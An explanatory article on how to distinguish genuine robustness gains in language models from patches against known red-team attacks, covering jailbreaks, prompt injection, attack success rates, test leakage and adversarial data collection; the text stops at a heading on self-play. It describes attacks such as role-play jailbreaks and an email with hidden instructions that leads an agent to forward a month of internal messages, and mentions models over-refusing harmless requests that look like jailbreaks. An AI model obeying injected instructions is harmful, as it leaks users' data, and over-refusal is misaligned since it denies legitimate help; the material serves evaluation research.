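# How to tell genuine robustness gains in language models from improvements produced by human red-teaming and patching

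## Robustness, red-teaming and patching explained

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Companies turn these models into chatbots and agents that read files, browse the web or send email on a user's behalf. Before release, the developer trains the model to refuse some requests, such as for help with building a weapon, and to take instructions only from people entitled to give them. Robustness is how well that behaviour holds up when someone tries to break it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) define it in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* as a model's ability to stay aligned and safe despite adversarial inputs.

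Developers improve robustness largely by attacking their own models, which they call red-teaming, and patching the flaws they find. The failure rate then falls, which may mean that the model has become harder to attack in general or only that it resists the attacks somebody has already tried.

### Adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial input is one that a person writes, or a program optimises, to make a model behave in a way its developer meant to prevent. For example, the developer of a hypothetical chatbot on a film website wants it to give short answers. If a visitor discovers that adding a long string of nonsense characters after a question makes the chatbot ramble for pages, that string is an adversarial input.

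A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose the film bot has been trained never to reveal an ending. A visitor asks it to play a cinema usher gossiping with a colleague after the show, and in that role it gives the ending away. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, separates the hazard, which is the harmful outcome (here, the spoiler), from the attack, which is the mechanism that produces it (the role-play). The distinction matters because the two vary independently. Role-play can be used with any forbidden request, and the same request can also be encoded or accompanied by a false claim of authority. Attacks that work by the same idea form an attack family.

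In a prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction that makes the model disobey its legitimate ones, often in material the model reads while working. A film review might contain white text on a white background instructing any AI reader to recommend the sequel. The more an agent can do, the more harm an injection can cause. In its September 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. One email contains hidden instructions to send the last month of internal messages, and the agent forwards them. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim, and the same email works on every susceptible agent that opens it.

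### The repair cycle

The cycle starts with testers, who try to make the model fail and record how they did it. They may be employees, contractors, members of the public in a competition, or software. Annotators, or another language model acting as grader, then review the transcripts and decide which attempts succeeded, what kind of harm resulted, and often what the model should have answered instead. Any mistakes at this stage carry through to every later step.

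Once failures are labelled, the developer can train the model further on the attacks paired with better answers. This is called adversarial training when the attacks succeeded against the model or an earlier version of it. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter, usually a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. A third option is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. All three are patches. Rewriting the system prompt is much the quickest and often comes first. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, reports that the company found weaknesses in some areas of child safety, dealt with most of them by updating the system prompt of its chat site, and was working to address them in training for future releases.

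Then the testers attack again, and the failure rate is lower, as expected. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same cycle from an outsider's perspective. They write that as soon as somebody reports a new attack, developers often add filters or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) against that specific attack. They accept this as a way of protecting users but object that it hides progress, because developers seldom announce the changes and an outsider can't tell whether this month's model is the same as last month's.

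### Where test attacks leak into training

A second test means little if the model has already been trained on the test material, which can happen at several stages. The earliest is pretraining, well before any safety work, when developers train their models on text from much of the public internet, including published attacks. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of systems that detect prompt injections, states that the public collections of such attacks almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern model. Rando and colleagues go further, saying that held-out test sets no longer really exist for these models.

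Test prompts can also enter a model's training data through safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) document a case in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They compared test prompts from seven public sources with Tülu 3, the public training data from which their models learned to refuse. Some of the prompts were in Tülu 3 because it includes jailbreaks collected from real use. The team searched for overlapping text and dropped the matches. This check requires access to the training data, so nobody outside the company can run it on a closed model.

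The repair cycle leaks test information whenever a developer patches the failures from a test and then reports a new score on the same test. Leakage is less obvious when a team builds five candidate patches and ships whichever scores best on held-out attacks. The team has fitted its choice to those attacks, even though no attack text has entered training. The test's grader can also leak if a defence uses it as an output filter and blocks whatever it would mark as harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that such a defence would by definition look perfectly safe.

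The usual remedy is to keep the test attacks secret. Maple and colleagues keep the MLCommons attacks private because developers can train against public prompts and raise their scores without making anything more robust. But the 264 plain requests underlying the attacks come from a public practice set, so a developer could know all the requests without knowing the attacks built from them.

### Counting successes

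The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), but people use the name for two different quantities. ASR per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. ASR per goal is the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved at least once within the number of attempts the test allows.

ASR per attempt and ASR per goal can give very different impressions. Anthropic reports both for a coding test in which Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions, the figures fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The probes therefore cut ASR by 78% per attempt and by 42% per goal.

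Repetition explains most of the difference. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this to a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from taking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better. They also gave 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with no jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

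Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical desktop without safeguards. A single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached practically 100% long before that. Some scenarios must have resisted all 200 attempts while others failed early, and a per-attempt average doesn't show this difference. A before-and-after comparison should use the same kind of attack success rate, with the same number of attempts, on both sides.

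### The generalisation ratio

An attack is known if it informed the training or patching of the model under test. Any other attack is unseen, whether it rewords a familiar trick or uses a new idea. The labels depend on the model as well as the attack, so a jailbreak that has circulated for a year is still unseen for a model whose training and patches never drew on it.

A developer who has measured ASR on both groups, before and after a round of repairs, can divide the relative fall on unseen attacks by the relative fall on known ones. "Generalisation ratio" is a label of convenience for the result, not an established term. With *K* for the ASR on known attacks, *U* for the ASR on unseen attacks, and 0 and 1 for before and after:

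generalisation ratio = [(*U*₀ − *U*₁) / *U*₀] ÷ [(*K*₀ − *K*₁) / *K*₀]

Here are two models with invented numbers, all of them ASR per attempt.

| Invented model | ASR on known attacks | Relative fall | ASR on unseen attacks | Relative fall | Generalisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% → 4% | 90% | 40% → 32% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Model B | 40% → 4% | 90% | 40% → 6% | 85% | 0.94 |

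Both models drop from 40% to 4% on the known attacks, so replaying only those attacks can't tell the models apart. But an unseen attack succeeds about five times as often against Model A as against Model B.

A ratio of 1 means that the repairs helped as much, proportionally, against unseen attacks as against known ones. A ratio of 0 means they didn't help against unseen attacks, and a negative ratio means the model got worse at resisting them. The ratio doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If both rates fall from 40% to 38% (again invented), the ratio is 1 even though the model has barely changed. A model that refuses every request also scores 1, so the ratio is of little use without a check on over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests.

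Small samples also make measured failure rates noisy. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on 75 of 150 prompts, for which the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 42% to 58%. With samples of that size, Model A's fall from 40% to 32% could easily be due to chance.

Known attacks are usually known because they worked on a particular model, so other models tend to resist them somewhat better even without patching. Chang and colleagues measured this on small models. They took the tenth of their jailbreak prompts that succeeded most often against one model and tried them on a second, which had the same data recipe and safety training but a separate pretraining run. The prompts succeeded about 7% less often on the second model. Anthropic describes a similar effect in a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan built from public competitions, where models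 that competitors had targeted do worse than models they hadn't, because the attacks were fitted to their targets. Part of the drop in the success of known attacks from one model generation to the next may therefore come from how the attacks were selected rather than from patching.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified 56.2% of the published prompts correctly and 49.7% of the new ones. The first filter resembles Model A and the second a weaker Model B, but these figures can't yield a generalisation ratio because there is no measurement from before the filters' training. Young also notes that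 the gap doesn't prove the published prompts had leaked. The new prompts hid their purpose behind plausible business or research settings and may have been harder to classify.

### From patch to genuine gain

"Patch" and "genuine gain" are better treated as two ends of a scale than as separate categories, because all training learns from examples, including any training that would produce a model nobody could break. At one end is a filter that blocks a single exact string. Further along, a model might refuse any paraphrase of that string, then the whole family of role-play attacks. At the far end, it would recognise the forbidden request however it was disguised.

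R2D2, a model that Beyer and colleagues discuss, falls somewhere between general robustness and patching. Its developers trained it against GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes the model open its reply with a set phrase of agreement. R2D2 resists GCG and does fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same kind of opening, so it learned more than a list of specific attacks. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request and relies much less on any set phrase.

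A model can also generalise from the wrong feature. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer may train a system to recognise what a jailbreak looks like, so that it refuses even harmless requests that look like one. Three of the five larger systems in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked the same requests plainly. These systems may have refused because of how the prompts looked, but they may also have been robust or failed to understand the disguised requests, or their answers may have been graded incorrectly.

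People who accept all of this still disagree about what falling attack success rates show. Some think the gains are mostly repairs against known attacks, which leave the model about as vulnerable to other attacks as before. Others think repairs add up, so that a model trained on enough sufficiently varied attacks also comes to resist new ones. A third group distrusts any fixed list of attacks and wants to see skilled attackers adapt their methods to the model and still fail. A fourth group, closer in outlook to ordinary computer security, assumes that some attacks will always succeed, and asks instead what resources a successful attack requires and how fast the developer fixes the weakness.

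## The view that models improve because known failures are repaired

Nobody disputes that developers hear about failures and then change their models. Sceptics think this accounts for most of the improvement. In their view, a failure goes away because somebody reported it, and similar unreported failures remain, so they would expect a generalisation ratio near 0.

A well-documented early argument of this kind concerned everyday questions that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, answered foolishly. Critics wrote the questions to make the model fail, though these weren't attacks in the sense used so far, since nobody was trying to get round a rule. The failures then went away, and people disagreed about why. The same question arises when a developer's attack success rate falls.

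### Failures that disappeared overnight

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a set of mistakes GPT-3 made when given the opening of a story to continue. In one story, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to take off the door and saw it in half. Marcus and Davis argued that the model had learned how people use words in relation to other words, and nothing about juice or doors. They granted that a longer prompt produced the right answer about the juice, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

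The economist Gary Smith made a similar collection in January 2022 and revisited it that March in *The AI Illusion* (Mind Matters, 2022). In January, he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. It gave four contradictory answers, including a question about whether he had a TV. On 18 March, it gave two answers, both advising against walking that way. GPT-3 had also made up explanations for a correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and the temperature in Pyongyang, but its new answer was that there was no known reason for one.

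Smith then looked for new failures and easily found some. When he asked whether a box or an angry cat is easier to catch, GPT-3 chose the box because boxes are larger than cats. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, it answered that this depended on the situation. Smith told one of his sons that somebody would probably fix these failures soon. The next day, GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch because it doesn't move, and it chose the match for the campfire. But when Smith asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, GPT-3 again answered that it depended on the situation.

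OpenAI's documentation mentioned a team of about 40 contractors who labelled data. Smith concluded that they were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand.

The argument was stronger than it may now sound. Smith had predicted the change. The improvements came on the questions Smith had asked, and a small change of wording was enough to bring back a bad answer. People correcting individual answers would have produced this pattern.

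### What the contractors did

The claim reached a wider audience when the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about it on a blog. Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, then asked OpenAI about it, and a spokesperson replied that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith withdrew the claim, though the overnight change still puzzled him. Gelman added a note calling the post misleading and replaced its title, which had credited GPT-3's performance to an army of hired humans.

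OpenAI did use contractors to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine model answers, and OpenAI trained a second model on these rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained InstructGPT by trial and error to write answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors did this work before release, and the model itself composed the answers to customers' questions.

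The source of the training prompts gives Smith's suspicion some support. Most came from customers trying earlier versions in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. A question that a critic entered there could therefore have ended up in a later model's training data, with a contractor's answer attached. This would count as repairing a known failure, though the process would be much slower and less targeted than Smith supposed.

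Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the training had taught anything beyond the examples, by keeping some customers' prompts out of it. On those prompts, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences. InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although its training contained very few of either.

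Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA includes some questions that were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. Part of any later gain might come from that choice, since a different model won't necessarily get the same questions wrong. Ouyang and colleagues therefore scored the remaining questions separately. On those, InstructGPT was still significantly more truthful than GPT-3, and the improvement was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

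### Testing the inference

Smith inferred that a person must have corrected a model's bad answer because the model later gave a good one. The answer could have improved for other reasons.

GPT-3 can give different answers to the same question because it draws each word at random from a range of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions sensibly, about 50 of its answers will be bad. A critic who publishes those 50 questions and asks them again the next day will get about 25 good answers, even if nobody has changed the model.

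This undermines two of Smith's comparisons. Smith had also retried the dining-table prompt and another from Marcus and Davis, in which a party guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and in 2022 GPT-3 completed both sensibly. But *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all the tests behind their article, and GPT-3 had already completed both prompts acceptably in 2020. It failed the table prompt at temperature 0 and passed it at a higher temperature, and did the reverse on the lemonade prompt. Their article printed the failures. A sensible answer to either prompt in 2022 is therefore no evidence that anything had changed.

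Chance explains the overnight change less well. Smith later added that GPT-3 gave the same evasive answer every time he asked on 18 March and the same good answer every time on 19 March. If the two answers were equally likely and Smith asked five times each day (invented figures), the probability of getting one answer every time on the first day and the other every time on the second would be 1 in 512.

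**A changed version.** OpenAI had just released text-davinci-002, which it called the latest version of GPT-3. Analytics India Magazine dates the release to 15 March 2022, three days before Smith's retest. People who put Smith's questions to both versions reported that the older one hedged, as GPT-3 had on 18 March, and the newer one answered directly, as it had on 19 March. Smith had probably used one version on the first day and the other on the second, without noticing. (The evasive answer about the box and the match, which came on the 19th, doesn't fit so neatly. It may have been a stray sample.)

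The improvement since January may have a similar cause. Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT 3 and Codex via the OpenAI API* reports that OpenAI had also recently made its Instruct models the default. Someone who asked "GPT-3" a question in January and again in March could easily have been using two different models.

This explanation rules out the overnight editors, but the new version could still have contained repairs. OpenAI could have trained text-davinci-002 on the exact questions its predecessor had gotten wrong, and Smith would have seen the same results.

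General fine-tuning on tens of thousands of ordinary prompts might improve a model's answers to Smith's questions even if none of them was among the prompts. The results on withheld customers make this likely, and so do the mistakes that remained. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT could still give long, hedging answers to simple questions, much like those Smith saw on 18 March. On this account, people did improve the answers, as Smith thought, but they did so by teaching the model a general way of answering.

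The blogger Scott Alexander favoured model size as the explanation for improvement. His 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* describes a cycle in which critics publish failures on prompts that supposedly require real understanding, somebody builds a bigger model that gets them right, and the critics find harder ones. Alexander gave the then-current version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he scored the newer version 4.5 out of six.

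Alexander also checked whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. He tried a conceptually similar prompt for each one and reported no sign of cheating. This is the right kind of check, because someone who patches one question has no reason to patch a different question that calls for the same knowledge. But he mentioned it only in an aside, without listing the substitute questions or their answers.

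The retest can't show that size was responsible, either. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, but the version Alexander used had also received further training, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its size. Ouyang and colleagues separated the two factors by training models of several sizes. Their smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so further training outweighed a hundredfold difference in size.

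That comparison concerns helpful answers, not resistance to attack, but robustness figures can have the same problem. When a new model is larger than the old one and has also had more safety training, a lower attack success rate doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

### Questions chosen because the model failed

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded to Alexander that the probability of a correct answer to any given question had gone up from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he thought the underlying problem, a lack of any model of the world, hadn't changed. New examples of the same kinds of failure were still easy to find. He also said that OpenAI might have put specific examples into the training data, and that outsiders had no way to tell because the company kept the data secret.

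Marcus and Davis then reran their whole collection, including the prompts that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that the newer version went off topic less and made subtler errors, but its score barely changed. By their count, GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of 157 tests (45%) in 2020 and 40 of 80 (50%) in 2022, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few questions.

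Some answers had got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander couldn't have found this decline because he retested only questions that GPT-3 had already failed, where its answers could only stay wrong or improve.

The criticism also applies to Marcus and Davis's own collection. Before the 2020 tests, they had tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered reasonably, without recording how many. Critics objected that there might have been a hundred discarded successes for every published failure. Marcus and Davis had disclosed the practice themselves. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and warned researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

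The published failures are real even though other prompts were discarded, and one example is enough to show that GPT-3 can go wrong about grape juice. But discarding prompts makes it impossible to say how often GPT-3 went wrong, and it also biases the comparison over time. By dropping prompts that an earlier GPT-3 had handled well, Marcus and Davis removed many of the cases in which a later version could have got worse. Their rerun is better than Alexander's at detecting deterioration, but it has a milder form of the same fault, which would tend to exaggerate the improvement. The improvement was very small anyway, which strengthens their case a little.

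Even the label "failure" was open to argument. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation to model developers, gave some of the prompts to people and reported the results in *Humans vs. Gary Marcus vs. Slate Star Codex*. In one prompt, a lawyer finds a stain on their suit trousers and has a clean, expensive bathing suit to hand. In GPT-3's completion, the lawyer wore the bathing suit to court, which Marcus and Davis marked as wrong. Six of the 15 people who completed the story also put the lawyer in the bathing suit. They may have been joking, but nothing in the prompt indicated to them or to GPT-3 that it was a test of common sense.

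### The reworded-neighbour test

Smith and Alexander each ran part of the right experiment. Smith changed a bat to a box, and Alexander tried conceptually similar questions, but neither tested enough questions to settle the dispute.

The first is repeated sampling. The experimenter asks each question perhaps 20 times at a recorded temperature and compares the shares of good answers, so that a lucky answer isn't mistaken for an improvement. The second is recording a dated model version with every answer. "GPT-3 on 19 March" could mean at least two models, so a name like "text-davinci-002" was more precise, even if it may not have referred to exactly one model.

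The next questions are reworded neighbours of the published ones. Each published question has several new neighbours, which require the same knowledge but use different words or objects. For the match and the bat, these might ask whether to light a candle with a lighter or a spoon, or which of three objects would help a camper who is cold. If a developer has repaired only the published question, the model should still fail the neighbours about as often as before.

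The last requirement is a set of control questions, written at the same time and to the same standard of difficulty, that the experimenter has never posted or typed into the developer's system. They are needed because a repair may improve answers to closely related questions but not to others. If the experimenter tests the old model on the controls to get a "before" score, the developer may then train on them. The experimenter can avoid this by waiting until the new version is out and testing both versions on the same day, but only if the developer keeps the old version available, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

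The explanations lead to different results:

| Explanation | Published questions | Reworded neighbours | Unpublished controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No real change over many samples | No real change | No real change |
| Repair of known failures | Large gain | Small gain or none | No gain |
| General fine-tuning or a larger model | Large gain | Similar gain | Similar gain |

A changed version has no row of its own because it is compatible with either of the last two rows. The test also cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size. To separate them, someone with access to the models has to vary one while holding the other fixed, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

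The generalisation ratio can summarise the result if we count wrong answers instead of successful attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old version gets 80% of both the published questions and the controls wrong. The new version gets 10% of the published questions wrong, a relative fall of 87.5%. If it still gets 72% of the controls wrong, the relative fall there is 10% and the ratio is 0.11, so Smith was right about repair even if he was wrong about the editors. If it gets only 16% of the controls wrong, the relative fall is 80% and the ratio is 0.91, which is strong evidence against the repair theory.

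The evidence from 2022 is fragmentary. Smith's question about the box supports the sceptics, while Alexander's unlisted checks count against them. Another user tried variations on Smith's question about adding sour milk to grape juice. The new version answered sensibly when the user replaced the sour milk with sour cream, but when the user also replaced the grape juice with wine, its answer was that this was a matter of personal preference. A few variations like these, without the old version's answers for comparison, can't show whether the model had received a narrow repair or had improved in general but was still unreliable.

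The same design also applies to jailbreaks. The neighbours would be the same trick with a different forbidden request, or the same request with its disguise reworded. The grader would have to judge the answers without knowing which version produced them.

### What survives of the view

Smith was wrong about the mechanism. Repairing individual questions could not explain why InstructGPT improved on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Smith's broader pessimism has also held up poorly. Only a year later, in Mind Matters' *The LLM Deep Fake* (2023), he called large language models far more impressive than they had been.

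Only Marcus's remark about secrecy still holds. Outsiders could not see what OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on, and for most of 2022 many of them wrongly assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained with the method in the InstructGPT paper. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the mistake, explaining that OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different method. The mistake had misled people who studied these models closely, including the person who wrote the correction. If they couldn't tell which method OpenAI had used to train a model, they had little hope of learning whether a particular question had been in its training data.

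Researchers who study attacks now make a narrower version of the argument. Rando and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers quietly train against newly reported attacks, so an attack works one month and fails the next, and nobody outside knows what changed. This is the problem Smith described, but without the editors. Maple and colleagues kept the MLCommons attacks private in 2026 because of the same worry. Both arguments hold even if models do learn something general, because they require only that a developer could have trained on the published attacks and that an outsider can't check.

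The best of Young's safety filters did far worse on new prompts than on published ones, as a sceptic of robustness gains would expect. But the comparison had no controls matched for difficulty, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to training on the published prompts.

Secrecy about training data is a good reason to give little weight to a better score on published attacks, but it isn't evidence that the improvement is only a patch. To show that the improvement is only a patch, a sceptic has to find close variants of the repaired attacks that still work about as often as they did before the repair.

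## The view that enough varied repairs produce general robustness

People who take the more optimistic view accept that any single repair may be narrow. But they think that if developers make thousands of repairs, and also train on close variants of each attack and on variants of those, the model will eventually have seen enough kinds of failure to cope with kinds nobody has found yet. The generalisation ratio would then get close to 1.

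### Why repeated rounds might generalise

Suppose the developer of the film bot pays testers a bonus for every spoiler they extract. In the first round, one tester finds that the cinema-usher role-play works, and soon most testers are writing role-plays. The developer trains the bot on them. In the second round, role-plays no longer earn the bonus, so testers ask for the ending in code, and in the third they pretend to be the film's director. Each round of training closes off the easiest remaining method, and the bonus gives testers a reason to look for a new one.

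Varying the attacks also changes what the bot has to learn. If every training attack is a role-play, the bot can pass by refusing role-plays. Once the attacks include codes and false directors, it needs either a separate rule for each disguise or one rule, "don't reveal the ending", that covers them all. Proponents hope that training settles on the single rule because it is simpler, but this isn't guaranteed, since a large model has room for many separate rules.

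In dynamic adversarial data collection, as researchers call this procedure, people write examples that fool a model, the developer retrains the model on them, and people then try to fool the new version. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued for the method in *Dynabench* and built a web platform for it. In one of their projects, trained analysts spent four rounds writing posts to fool a hate-speech classifier, and after each round the team retrained the classifier on the new posts and all the earlier data. For about half the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a minimally altered version with the opposite label, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by reacting to suspicious words. The classifier improved substantially over the four rounds on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and reached 94% by the end. This is encouraging, but the team did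 not train a comparison classifier on the same amount of ordinary data, so the improvement may come partly from having 41,255 more examples rather than from how people wrote them.

Kiela and colleagues also worried that if testers concentrate on one weakness, a model may forget what it learned in earlier rounds. The film bot, for example, might learn to recognize people posing as directors but start being fooled again by people posing as ushers. The researchers recommended testing every new version on the data from all previous rounds, and using several different models as targets so that the examples don't fit the quirks of one.

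### One round of adversarial questions

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised comparison of adversarial and ordinary training data for reading comprehension rather than for resisting attacks. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that the passage answers. The team randomly assigned the 741 workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model of the time, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. Everyone received the same base pay, and workers in the first two groups could double theirs by fooling the model with all five questions. The team then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

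On tests that other researchers had built by fooling models, training on the adversarial questions usually worked better than training on ordinary ones. RoBERTa, a third model, answered 12.8% of the questions on the hardest such test exactly right after training on ordinary questions, and 21.9% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. But ordinary questions usually worked better for 12 tests from other subject areas, and BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, it scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training. One of the few tests on which adversarial data often helped was DROP, whose creators had also built it by fooling a model.

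The wording of the questions may explain this. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about them less. Over a single round, the incentive meant to produce variety can therefore reduce it, because writers concentrate on the first weakness they find and nobody retrains the model to fix it.

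Kaushik and colleagues also compared training on adversarial questions that had fooled the model with training on a random selection of all the questions the adversarial writers had produced. The random selection typically gave better results, both on the adversarial tests and on the other 12. If the same holds for jailbreak attempts, a developer who keeps only the successful ones is discarding useful training data.

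### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

A single round can't show what happens when the model keeps changing, and running the process on a broad task for years would be very expensive. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) made repeated rounds practical by limiting the task to ten paragraphs from old books. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. With so little text, 20 rounds could cover much of what there was to ask.

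Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 statements per round. The first group had no model to fool. The second tried to fool a model that stayed fixed for all 20 rounds. The third began with the same model, but the team retrained it after every round on everything the group had written so far. Workers in the second and third groups earned a bonus for each valid statement that fooled the model. One successful statement, about the scientist Michael Faraday's family, was "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires the model to count relatives. Other workers checked every label, and about 7,000 statements from each group passed.

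For the final test, three members of the team and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs. They worked without a model, so the test's design didn't favour adversarial data, as it might have if they had written the statements to fool one. After the team removed 21 unclear statements, human workers labelled 93.2% of the rest correctly.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. Then its benefits levelled off, while the adversarial data kept helping. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's statements scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. The model trained on the second group's statements came in between. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value because a small number helped more than many ordinary ones. Even the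 best model still made more than twice as many errors as people did, despite training on about 700 statements for each paragraph.

The three sets of statements also differed in ways that fit the explanation:

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of each statement to its closest match (lower means more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
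| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a model can guess without reading the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Test score of a newer model, ALBERT, trained on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

By the similarity measure, people who attacked the fixed model repeated themselves slightly more than people who had no model, while those who attacked the retrained model repeated themselves least. This is what one would expect if retraining the model forces testers to find new ideas, but the differences are small, and some of the other measures already improved with the fixed model. No worker had tried to fool ALBERT, yet it made 16% fewer errors with the third group's data than with ordinary data, so the statements were useful to more than the model they were written against.

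### Whether the number of rounds explains the difference

Wallace and colleagues suggested that difficult, varied examples are hard to learn from in small numbers and help only in bulk. If so, the 2021 question-answering study stopped too early, since ordinary data was also still ahead at that stage of the 20-round experiment. This is plausible, but more rounds mean both more adversarial data and more retraining of the target. The group with the fixed model had more adversarial data without the retraining, and its data still beat ordinary data by a statistically significant margin. So the quantity of data accounts for part of the gain, and retraining the target accounts for another part.

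The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues found the harm on passages from other subject areas, whereas the 26% improvement came on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues also tried their final models on two standard inference tests with other texts. All three scored about the same, and no better than the model they had started from. Twenty rounds therefore avoided the harm but, like one round, produced no broader benefit. In the film bot example, this is as if testers spent 20 rounds on the endings of ten films and the bot got much better at protecting those ten. On this evidence, it wouldn't protect an eleventh any better than before.

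A third experiment from the same year found an advantage for adversarial data. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) collected question-answering data in a single round, but the target was a stronger model that had already trained on earlier adversarial questions. One model was then trained on 2,000 adversarial questions and another on 2,000 ordinary ones. On tests from the same collection that Kaushik and colleagues had used for other subject areas, the model trained on adversarial questions scored 58.8 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 52.0 for the other model.

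An optimist can fairly reply that the target's earlier training counts as earlier rounds. But the workers fooled this target with fewer than 2% of their questions, so almost all of the "adversarial" data consisted of questions it had answered correctly, and repairing failures can hardly explain the benefit. More likely, people write harder and more varied questions when they face a strong model, and the variety produces the benefit whether or not the model answers correctly. The data sets were small, and Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial data tends to help more when there is little of it, so the advantage might shrink with larger ones.

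### GPT-Red's self-play, step by step

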